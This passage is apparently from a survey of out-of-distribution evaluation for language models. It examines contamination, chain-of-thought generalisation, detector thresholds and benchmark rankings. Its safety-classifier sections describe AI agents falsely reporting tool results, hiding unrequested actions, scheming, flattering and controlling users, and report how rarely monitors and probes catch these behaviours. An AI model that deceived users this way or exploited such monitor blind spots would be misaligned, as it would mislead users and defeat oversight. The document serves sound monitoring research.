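| Training material | MuSR puzzles with a copy in training | Other MuSR puzzles | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
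| Reworded copies | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar texts that are not copies | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

The accuracy gain was the same on puzzles that had no copy in training, so memorized answers can't explain it. The model probably learned how to approach MuSR puzzles, with help from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. New questions in a familiar format may therefore be no more OOD than the old ones.

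The experiment doesn't separate contamination from ordinary practice, because the similar texts were not MuSR-style puzzles. Training on new MuSR-style puzzles unrelated to any test item would help separate the two. The control is also weak, since Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on TrueDetective. The gains did transfer in the case of MBPP, where training on reworded copies of its problems raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%.

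In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on data with four reworded copies of each selected MuSR puzzle per 10,000 examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP. All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles that weren't copied than they did after clean training. However, the training data included copies of 125 puzzles, which together made up 5% of it.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that none of this matters if developers can include every common task in the training data. Such training might be enough for the bank's routine requests. But a high score would then justify trusting the chatbot only with requests like those in its training data, and the bank still couldn't tell which those are.

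### Training a model from scratch

Researchers can be certain about what is OOD if they create all the training data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this with two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Small language models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

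The models were perfect on combinations of operations from their training data. When that data included every combination except applying the second operation twice, they got both the steps and the answer right on the missing combination in only 0.01% of cases. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Contamination can't explain these drops, and the missing combination is no harder than the others, so the distribution shift must be responsible.

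However, scoring the steps and the answer together can exaggerate a failure. Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other scored 0% by this measure because they wrote the steps in the familiar order. Every final answer was still correct, since the order doesn't affect the result. A very small amount of training on new combinations also restored accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues' theory doesn't establish their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. In their theory, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. When the test queries never occur in training, this limit is higher than the worst possible error, so failure is possible but doesn't follow from the theory.

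Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic result for models that have learned each step but never the complete chain. They prove that

error on the whole chain ≤ C · (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

where C doesn't depend on the number of steps, T. Long chains can therefore work if each step is reliable enough. In their experiments on symbol sequences, models trained with intermediate steps generalised from short chains to longer ones, while models trained without those steps did not. Keeping an explicit record of the current state was crucial.

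The two results are compatible if the models in the first study had not learned steps they could reuse. Their training included both operations, but never a query that required the second operation twice, so even the first step began from an unfamiliar input. Liang, Yuan and Zhou's theory adds a penalty when the inputs to individual steps differ between training and use. A chatbot that has learned to check a balance and to convert currencies might therefore combine the two, but only if it can recognise each step in the new request.

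## Safety classifiers tested on unfamiliar data

A bank's chatbot might interpret a customer's request correctly but then report that a failed transfer went through. Developers often run a safety classifier alongside a chatbot to catch such conversations, and researchers test whether the classifier still works on conversations unlike those in its training data.

These tests use the same metrics, but harmful conversations are now the positive class, so AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. On unfamiliar data, it therefore measures how well the classifier generalises, not how well it detects OOD inputs. For example, a classifier that gave every Swahili conversation the same high score and every English conversation a lower one would separate the two languages perfectly, but its AUROC on the Swahili conversations would be 50%.

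Safety studies also tend to fix the false positive rate rather than the false negative rate. They report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful conversations a classifier catches when it may flag only 1% of harmless ones. The limit has to be low because harmful conversations are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at a 1% false-positive rate. False-positive rates up to 1% occupy only 1% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they can add at most one percentage point to the area. A classifier could have an AUROC of 99% and still catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme result for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, used to detect falsification by AI agents. The probe's AUROC was 97.9%, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified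 runs at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

### MOOD and its restricted training set

Developers have trained public safety classifiers on many known failures, so researchers struggle to find failures that are new to them. Any they did find would probably be in the next generation's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), allows only a pretrained model, 533,620 examples of general instruction following and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The pretraining text may still describe the failures in the test sets, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as unsafe mostly in later training.

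Four of the seven test sets contain unusual prompts. One contains jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer, and another contains requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. The other two involve deception with software tools. In one, the assistant misrepresents what its tools can do or have done, as in the bank's failed transfer, and in the other it hides actions the user never requested. The remaining three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses: scheming towards a hidden goal, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user.

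Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the data for each type of failure. It flagged the relevant failure in at least 92.8% of the conversations from each test set and usually in less than 1% of the training data. The main exception was controlling behaviour, which it flagged in 7.8% of the safety training conversations. The researchers attribute most matches in the training data to mistakes by the judging model. If some of those matches are genuine, the "controlling" test set is less unfamiliar than the others, which could help explain why the classifiers did best on it.

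The baseline is a guard model, a language model with further training to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The researchers also tested an ensemble of five guard models and an instruction-following model that rated conversations from a written prompt. Finally, they combined the guard model with perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance, or both:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

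They chose λ without using out-of-distribution data, taking the largest value that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations from the training distribution. At its threshold, each method flags 1% of safe in-distribution conversations. The table gives recall for versions built on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
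| Unsafe conversations (ID) | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Misrepresented tool use | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
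| Average of the seven OOD sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper gives averages of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% for the guard model combined with both OOD scores, but those averages include the ID conversations in the first row. Without them, the guard model caught fewer than a third of the failures, and adding the two scores raised that by about 8 points. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members made much the same mistakes. None of the methods reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code, so the bank could not rely on any of them to catch the false transfer message.

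Allowing more false positives improves the guard model's recall about as much as adding the OOD scores. In an appendix, where some averages differ slightly from those in the main results, raising the limit on false positives from 1% to 2% increases the model's average recall (with the ID set included) from 38.8% to 44.1%. Adding both OOD scores at the 1% limit increases it to 44.8%. At a limit of 0.5%, adding both scores increases recall by less than 2 points.

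Feng and colleagues also report that adding OOD detection to a small guard model helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger. This is true of the Qwen2.5 models but not of Gemma 2. The smallest Qwen2.5 model with both scores averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the largest Qwen2.5 guard model alone. The 2B Gemma 2 model with both scores averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27B guard model alone.

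The OOD scores also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. On 500 safe conversations in Swahili, the guard model alone raised no false alarms, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis distance reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This is easy to do for a language the bank knows its customers use, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and the bank would have to add examples for each new kind of harmless message.

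More varied training data might make OOD scores less necessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data plus six of the test sets, then tested them on the seventh. Since some test sets resemble each other, they compared each model with the pooled alarms of six guard models that had each trained on one extra set. With Gemma 2 9B, the model with varied training caught more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). They conclude that variety helps with only some failures. However, the comparison probably understates the benefit, because each of the six pooled models could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%.

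A developer may also want to know whether a harm is of a new type. *ProGuard* (2025) tests whether models can recognize this by removing half of the harm categories from a list and asking whether unsafe content belongs to one of the remaining categories. This task was difficult for most models.

A classifier's score also depends on the harmless examples in the test. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports results for ShieldGemma, a public safety classifier, on two sets of harmless prompts. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, its AUROC was about 99% and its recall at 1% false positives was 80% to 95%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. When they were prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, AUROC fell to 76% to 86% and recall to 15% to 31%. Another public classifier, WildGuard, had a recall of at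 least 97.5% in every combination of harmful and harmless prompts, so the harder prompts were not inherently ambiguous.

### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Probes are cheap to run because they use activations that the language model computes anyway. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to recognise three things:

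- Deception. The training pairs contain the same true fact, but the instructions before it tell the assistant to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the fact.
- High stakes. The training data are artificial user messages about situations where mistakes would or would not have serious consequences.
- Sycophancy. The assistant either agrees with a professor's false claim or states the truth.

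The researchers compared logistic regression with a simpler method that takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes. They also compared ways of combining a text's tokens, including one in which the probe learned a weight for each token. The table includes the probe with the best pooled OOD AUROC for each behaviour and, for two behaviours, the learned-weight version. Dashes mark sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, which are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

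| Behaviour and probe | ID, AUROC / recall at 1% false positives | OOD test set | OOD, AUROC / recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, logistic regression, average over tokens | 100.0% / – | Same answers in honest and deceptive scenarios | 97.4% / – |
| Deception, logistic regression, average over tokens | 100.0% / – | Role-play with different answers | 70.6% / 7.8% |
| High stakes, logistic regression, average over tokens | 99.3% / 86.2% | Real conversations | 77.4% / 5.1% |
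| High stakes, learned weights | 99.6% / 94.4% | Real conversations | 75.5% / 7.3% |
| Sycophancy, difference of averages, last token | 97.6% / 86.2% | Arithmetic claims | 87.9% / 20.0% |
| Sycophancy, learned weights | 97.4% / 86.5% | Arithmetic claims | 86.1% / 5.0% |

On real conversations, the best high-stakes probe still scored a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one about three times in four, but at a 1% false positive rate it missed 95% of the high-stakes conversations. The threshold was set using each test set's own negative examples, so poor threshold transfer cannot explain the misses. Some low-stakes conversations must have scored higher than nearly all the high-stakes ones.

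The two sycophancy probes differ by less than 2 points in OOD AUROC but by 15 points in recall. The recall gap is uncertain because the threshold depends on about five of the 500 truthful replies in the arithmetic set. The probes may also have learned to recognise agreement in general. Genuine agreement with correct claims made up 29% of the negative training examples, but Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well the probes separated it from sycophancy.

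Performance fell least where the new data kept the training format. In the first deception set, as in the training pairs, identical answers follow different instructions, and the arithmetic set uses the same template as the other sycophancy data. Role-play and real conversations change the format, and AUROC on them fell by 20 to 30 points. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of 2,000 deception probes, also finds that results depend on the type of deception. On one of its data sets, matching the probe to the type raised AUROC from 37.4% to 69.7%.

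Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains why McKenzie and colleagues, who created the high-stakes data, reached an AUROC of about 96% on the same real conversations with a 70B model. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared 8B and 70B models, the larger model scored only about 3 points higher, while the two studies' learned-weight probes differed by 20 points. Other differences in how the researchers built the probes probably contributed to that gap too.

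### Thresholds carried over to new data

A deployed classifier has to use a threshold chosen before the new data arrived. For detectors of AI-written text, that threshold can work poorly on new data even when AUROC is high. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained a RoBERTa detector on a varied collection of texts and tested it on local news articles, some written by humans and others by three newer language models. Its AUROC was 99.5%, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 48% of the AI-written articles. It wrongly flagged just one of the 1,199 human-written articles, so the threshold was much too strict.

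At the same threshold, the detector flagged 16.95% of human-written Wikipedia introductions. The AI-written introductions came from a different, older model, so the recall figures are hard to compare, but the choice of model cannot affect the share of human texts flagged. Morloher and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on in-distribution validation data. That would not solve both problems, because a lower threshold would catch more AI-written news but also flag more human-written Wikipedia introductions.

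*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) sets one threshold on in-distribution data and uses it for every test set, much as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tests such a threshold in eight languages, after setting it on English data to flag 5% of human texts. It flagged more than 5% in seven of the eight. The rate was highest in Spanish, at 11.82%, although the detector's AUROC of 88.8% was the best of any method tested on those texts.

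Resetting a classifier's threshold works only if its scores still separate the classes. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a test on social media posts about disasters, one detector flagged 39.0% of AI-written posts and 37.8% of human ones at its original threshold. With a threshold chosen for disaster posts, it flagged 10.4% of AI-written posts and 6.7% of human ones, so resetting the threshold did not make the detector useful for these posts.

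A detector can also separate most texts and still fail at a strict limit. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa detectors on one benchmark and tested them on others.

| Training benchmark | Test benchmark | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (mixed texts) | FAID (academic writing) | 92.0% | 4.2% |
| MAGE (mixed texts) | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 93.1% | 52.9% |
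| FAID | IntelLabs | 94.9% | 83.2% |
| MIRAGE | IntelLabs | 99.5% | 89.1% |

The first three AUROCs are within 3 points of one another, while recall ranges from 4.2% to 83.2%. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 92% would correspond to a recall of about 37%. Shen and colleagues found a likely cause in a separate test on unseen topics, where their detector gave many human-written texts a near-certain probability of being machine-written. A threshold that flags only 1% of human texts has to be above nearly all of these scores, and few AI-written texts score that high. Training on several benchmarks at once helped, but recall on a new benchmark remained far below recall on familiar data.

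The bank can estimate the classifier's false-positive rate without labelling any conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the share of conversations the classifier flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. If that share rose from 1% to 5% after the bank added a new service, most of the additional flags would be false alarms, unless harmful conversations had become much more common. Recall is harder to check, because the bank would need examples of harmful conversations from the new service.

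## Whether results on one benchmark predict results on another

A bank choosing a model usually has only a few public test results, none of them from its own customers. These results are useful if a model that does well on one unfamiliar data set tends to do well on others. To check this, some researchers follow a single model through training to see whether its scores on different test sets rise and fall together, while others rank many models on each test set and compare the rankings.

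### Following one model through training

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT from 2022 and OLMo2 from 2024, on natural language inference. The models had between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, and each trained on only 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. The researchers then tested each model out of distribution on whichever of those two data sets it had not trained on, and on WNLI (pronouns), SciTail (science exam questions), RTE, HANS, ANLI and PAWS (sentence pairs with scrambled wording). They removed all items labelled "neutral", because data sets differ in how they use that label. The remaining questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

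They scored each model on all eight data sets at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. A plain correlation between two OOD sets would say little, because early training tends to raise every score at once. They therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that ID accuracy can predict:

1. For each OOD set, fit a curve that predicts the OOD score from ID accuracy at the same checkpoint.
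2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder, or residual, is how much better or worse the model did than its ID accuracy suggests.
3. Correlate the residuals of the two OOD sets.

If the curves are straight lines, there is a formula for the result:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ · r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD sets, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. Suppose the two OOD sets correlate at 0.80 and each correlates at 0.90 with ID accuracy. If ID accuracy were all they had in common, their correlation would be 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The partial correlation is therefore (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The two sets looked closely related, but they share almost nothing beyond their link to ID accuracy.

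Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations. A pair of OOD sets could have a positive partial correlation with one model and a negative one with another, and the result also depended on whether the model had trained on SNLI or MNLI. The correlations didn't get stronger in larger models.

The next table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples. Each figure is an average over three runs, using the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy.

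| Model and training set | MNLI | SNLI | WNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B, MNLI | 89.0 (ID) | 86.8 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| OPT 30B, SNLI | 86.0 | 96.1 (ID) | 52.0 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B, MNLI | 87.4 (ID) | 81.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| OLMo2 32B, SNLI | 84.1 | 98.0 (ID) | 73.9 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

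OPT 30B trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. Testing it only on MNLI would have suggested that it generalised well. The choice between OPT and OLMo2 also depends on the test set. After training on SNLI, they scored within 2 points of each other on MNLI and RTE, but OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 was 20 points ahead on PAWS.

### What the partial correlations can support

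If the partial correlation is near zero, a developer who already knows a checkpoint's ID accuracy would learn little about its score on one OOD set by testing it on the other. The OOD scores can still be predictable from ID accuracy, which accounts for 81% of the variation in each of them in the worked example.

Partial correlations are also very sensitive to noise when ID accuracy explains most of the variation. In the same example, raising the plain correlation from 0.80 to 0.85 would change the partial correlation from −0.05 to 0.21, and lowering it to 0.75 would change it to −0.32. With 20 independent checkpoints, a true partial correlation of zero would often produce estimates as far out as 0.4 in either direction, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Boglioni and colleagues report no margins of error for the correlations, so some of the sign changes may be due to chance.

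Some of the scores were also at chance level. OPT never got far from 50% on PAWS, so the changes in its score there can't reflect changes in ability. They could reflect a changing preference for "yes" or "no". If "yes" is right for 60% of one test set and 40% of another, a guessing model that starts to favour "yes" will gain on the first and lose on the second, and the two scores will look negatively correlated.

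Training on so few examples adds more noise. OLMo2 32B trained on MNLI averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, which is consistent with two runs near 96% and one near 53%. The amount of training data also affected which model was better. When trained on 128 SNLI examples, OPT 30B beat OPT 13B on MNLI, SciTail, RTE and HANS, but with 32 examples it did worse on all four.

The study covers one task, with very small training sets and models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. The study is good evidence that one OOD score is not enough to assess robustness, but weaker evidence that OOD scores are unrelated in general.

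### Comparing rankings of models

The main earlier study of rankings is by Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*. The 2025 paper describes it as a study of natural language inference, but it is about compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In SCAN, one of its four data sets, a model has to turn commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of the data and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

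τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ between two splits was 0.22, meaning that about 9 of the 15 possible pairs of the six kinds of model were in the same order on both splits. Random rankings would match on 7.5 pairs on average. Repeated training runs on a single split had an average τ of 0.76, or about 13 matching pairs. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7. BART, for example, scored 78.6% on the new combinations in COGS, a set of sentences to translate into logical formulas, but 0.4% on a SCAN split where T5 scored 95.0%.

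Sun and colleagues then looked for the reason.

| Comparison | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Both data sets written by people | 0.54 |
| Same data set, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different data sets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| Both data sets generated by rules | 0.22 |
| One written by people, one generated by rules | 0.19 |

Two splits meant to test the same skill agreed slightly less in ranking models than two splits of the same data set that test different skills. When the researchers split all four data sets so that the test items were longer than the training items, the average τ between rankings was only 0.16. The choice of words also affected the rankings. Replacing some words with invented strings sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch. On one SCAN split, τ between the original and altered versions was at most 0.29.

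Part of the disagreement probably comes from splits that nearly every model failed. On one SCAN split, five of the six models scored 1.1% or less, so their ranking means very little. However, the researchers found no link between the average score on two splits and how well their rankings agreed, so very low scores can't fully explain the disagreement.

In natural language inference, model rankings agree between some pairs of test sets but not others. The averages from Boglioni and colleagues provide a rough check across the seven models trained on 128 SNLI examples. The rank correlation is 0.86 between MNLI and RTE but −0.57 between SciTail and PAWS, mostly because the OPT models did better on SciTail and the OLMo2 models did better on PAWS. With only seven models, the negative correlation could be due to chance.

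*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) measures how the scores of ten models, with three runs each, correlate across several adversarial inference sets. Scores on HANS correlated better with scores on two sets built from natural sentences than with scores on sets that add phrases such as "and true is true". They correlated poorly with scores on a set that changes a few words of a sentence. The paper attributes this to models being able to use word overlap as a shortcut on both sets. That explanation works only if the shortcut gives the right answer on one set and the wrong answer on the other, because a shared weakness should otherwise make the scores rise and fall together.

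Rankings held up much better in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). The researchers built new test sets in the style of SQuAD, using passages from other sources. SQuAD scores linearly predicted scores on each new set, although most of the new sets were harder. GLUE-X shows a similar pattern in its averages, and Yang and colleagues found that its drops grew with the size of the shift. The agreement in question answering was probably close because the researchers changed only the source of the passages, whereas PAWS and SciTail differ in far more than their sources.

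Even a single benchmark can rank the same models differently depending on how its questions are weighted. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then changed how much each question counted. Scores moved by up to 10%, and models moved by up to 5 places in a ranking of up to 14. Having many near-identical questions in a benchmark raises the scores of models that happen to be good at that kind of question.

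The problem extends beyond OOD tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the rankings of at least 18 models on commonsense benchmarks and on practical tasks, and finds that models typically move by six or seven places. Random shuffling would move each model by an average of about six places if there were 18 models and about eight if there were 25, so the commonsense rankings seem to offer little help in choosing a model.

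### Why the two approaches can disagree

Two benchmarks can rank models the same way even if, during each model's training, gains on one coincide with losses on the other. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model average 60%, 70% and 80% on both of two test sets. During training, each model alternates between two states. In the first, it scores 3 points above its average on the first set and 3 points below on the second, and in the other state the reverse. The two sets rank the models identically, but within any single run their correlation is −1. Pooling all six results gives a correlation of 0.76.

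A bank choosing between finished models needs to know whether different benchmarks rank them similarly, while a developer deciding when to stop fine-tuning needs to compare benchmark results within a single run. Boglioni and colleagues criticise the ranking approach for not controlling for in-distribution accuracy or for the models' size and quality. This is a fair criticism when asking whether two test sets measure a common skill, but the bank wants the better model even if it is better because of its size.

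If no public ranking is reliable enough, the bank can still predict a model's accuracy on its emails without labelling them. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes three approaches, which use the model's confidence on the new data, the distance between the new data and the training data, or how often several models agree. The confidence approach would have failed on the inference sets where classifiers stayed confident but were wrong.

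### Scores that change from run to run

Both approaches also need scores that stay roughly the same when researchers retrain the model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) showed that copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores could differ widely on HANS. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several models ten times with different random seeds. Scores barely changed on MNLI and SNLI but varied by about 4 points on HANS and 10 on a test of numerical reasoning.

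They traced most of this to test items that succeed or fail together. If a retrained model gets each of N items right with probability p, and c is the average correlation between the results on two items, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

SD = √( p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1) · c) )

For 1,000 unrelated items and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. If c is just 0.05, the standard deviation rises to 9.0 points, and adding more items of the same kind barely reduces it. HANS is vulnerable to this because its sentences come from a small number of templates, so a model that misreads one template gets hundreds of items wrong.

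Zhou and colleagues also anticipated the 2025 study by correlating results on different test sets across checkpoints. Correlations between MNLI and SNLI were above 0.95, while those for most other pairs were much lower. They did not control for ID accuracy, so the high figures partly reflect general improvement during training. Their results also suggest that comparisons using one run per model can mislead, because results on two unstable test sets can differ even if both sets measure the same skill.

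### Adversarial and OOD scores

Results on one kind of robustness benchmark might also predict results on another kind. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* compares two tests with deliberately altered inputs, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, with two that it treats as OOD, Flipkart (Indian product reviews) and DDXPlus (medical diagnosis problems). The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B with plain prompts and with two methods that clean up or rewrite the input first.

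They report that the relationship between adversarial and OOD scores was neutral for the 7B model, negative for the 13B model and positive for Mixtral. These labels are based on very little data. For each model, they took the accuracy of three or four prompting strategies on each benchmark, rescaled it so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best 1, and used the slope of a fitted line as the correlation.

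The rescaling gives small differences the same weight as large ones. For Llama 2 13B, the strategies ranged from 58.3% to 80.9% on PromptRobust but only from 16.0% to 21.8% on DDXPlus. The DDXPlus test had 100 problems, so its range amounts to about six problems, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The DDXPlus results also seem to contain a misprint. The paper lists an accuracy of 60.0% and a recall of 16.0% for one strategy with the 7B model, although accuracy and recall are identical in the other 11 cases. If the researchers used the 60.0% to calculate the slope for the 7B model, that slope is wrong.

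The paper explicitly assumes that Flipkart and DDXPlus are OOD for all three models, but doesn't test this. The researchers later doubt the assumption for Mixtral on Flipkart, because Mixtral improved with every strategy there. If Mixtral had been trained on similar reviews, its positive slope would not be evidence of OOD robustness.

The slopes also show only whether a prompting strategy that helps on one kind of test helps on the other, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. With plain prompts, the ranking of the models was much more consistent. Mixtral did best, Llama 2 13B came second and Llama 2 7B came last on three of the four benchmarks, and on AdvGLUE++ the top two were within half a point of each other. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but here again, ranking models gives a different impression from following one model across prompting strategies.

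### Whether detector rankings hold

Changing the kind of shift can reverse the ranking of detectors, as it did with MSP and perplexity. But rankings can be fairly stable when the ID data and the classifier stay the same. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) trained RoBERTa on seven categories of news headlines and tested eight detectors. The table gives AUROCs for six of them.

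| Detector | Other news categories | Tweets | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 80.1 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 98.1 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| MSP | 74.2 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 76.6 | 84.4 | 69.3 |

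The nearest-neighbour detector was best on every OOD set, and five of the six detectors ranked in the same order throughout. The exception was ViM, which combines embeddings with the classifier's raw outputs. It came second on tweets, SST-2 and the other news categories, but did worse than MSP on IMDB and Yelp. Text length may explain this, since the headlines and SST-2 texts average about 10 words and tweets about 30, whereas Yelp reviews average 133 and IMDB reviews 231.

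The researchers also shuffled words among headlines from the known categories, which destroys their meaning but keeps their vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour detector still performed best, but its AUROC was only 67.6%. A detector can therefore rank first consistently without being good enough for a particular kind of input.

This comparison used one ID data set for all six columns, and changing the ID data can matter more. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested detectors on four ID data sets, and its own detector was best on three. AUROC was several points lower when the classifier had been trained on SST-2, and the best language model for the new detector also depended on the ID data.

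In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) image sets, first with all the training data and then with a tenth of it. They did not tune the detectors on OOD data.

| Comparison by AUROC | Wins out of 16, all training data | Wins out of 16, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 | 13 |
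| Mahalanobis distance over MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector won all its comparisons, hence the phrase "no true state of the art" in the paper's title. But ODIN beat MSP quite consistently, so there is still some basis for choosing between detectors. The large reversal came from changing the amount of training data. The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how the embeddings vary in every direction, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute its decline to the difficulty of estimating this from few examples. A ranking from a study with thousands of messages per intent may therefore not hold for a bank with ten.

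Two artificial data sets in the same paper show that which detector does better can depend on where the OOD inputs lie. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the ID points and far from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier assigns them extremely high confidence, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low, so MSP has an AUROC of 100%. But a few stray ID points lie near the OOD points, and the distance has an AUROC of only 32.5%. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly, so ID accuracy can't be used to choose between the detectors.

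More recent models still show this dependence on the data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports results for three models that match images to text (CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core), using one detection score, and the order of the models changes with the data. CLIP has the lowest figure of the three when handwritten digits are ID and images of letters are OOD, and the highest when pet photographs are ID and one of the standard near-OOD sets is OOD.

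### Whether generalisation and detection go together

A classifier that generalises well can get a lower detection score on background shift. Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of the bank's chat messages correctly. On emails, classifier A scores 88% and keeps its high confidence, while classifier B scores 60% and its confidence drops. MSP will separate emails from chat messages better with B, so B will score higher on a benchmark that counts emails as OOD inputs to reject, even though A is the better choice for the bank. The results from Arora and colleagues fit this pattern, since MSP detected Yelp reviews poorly when the classifier was as accurate on them as on in-distribution data.

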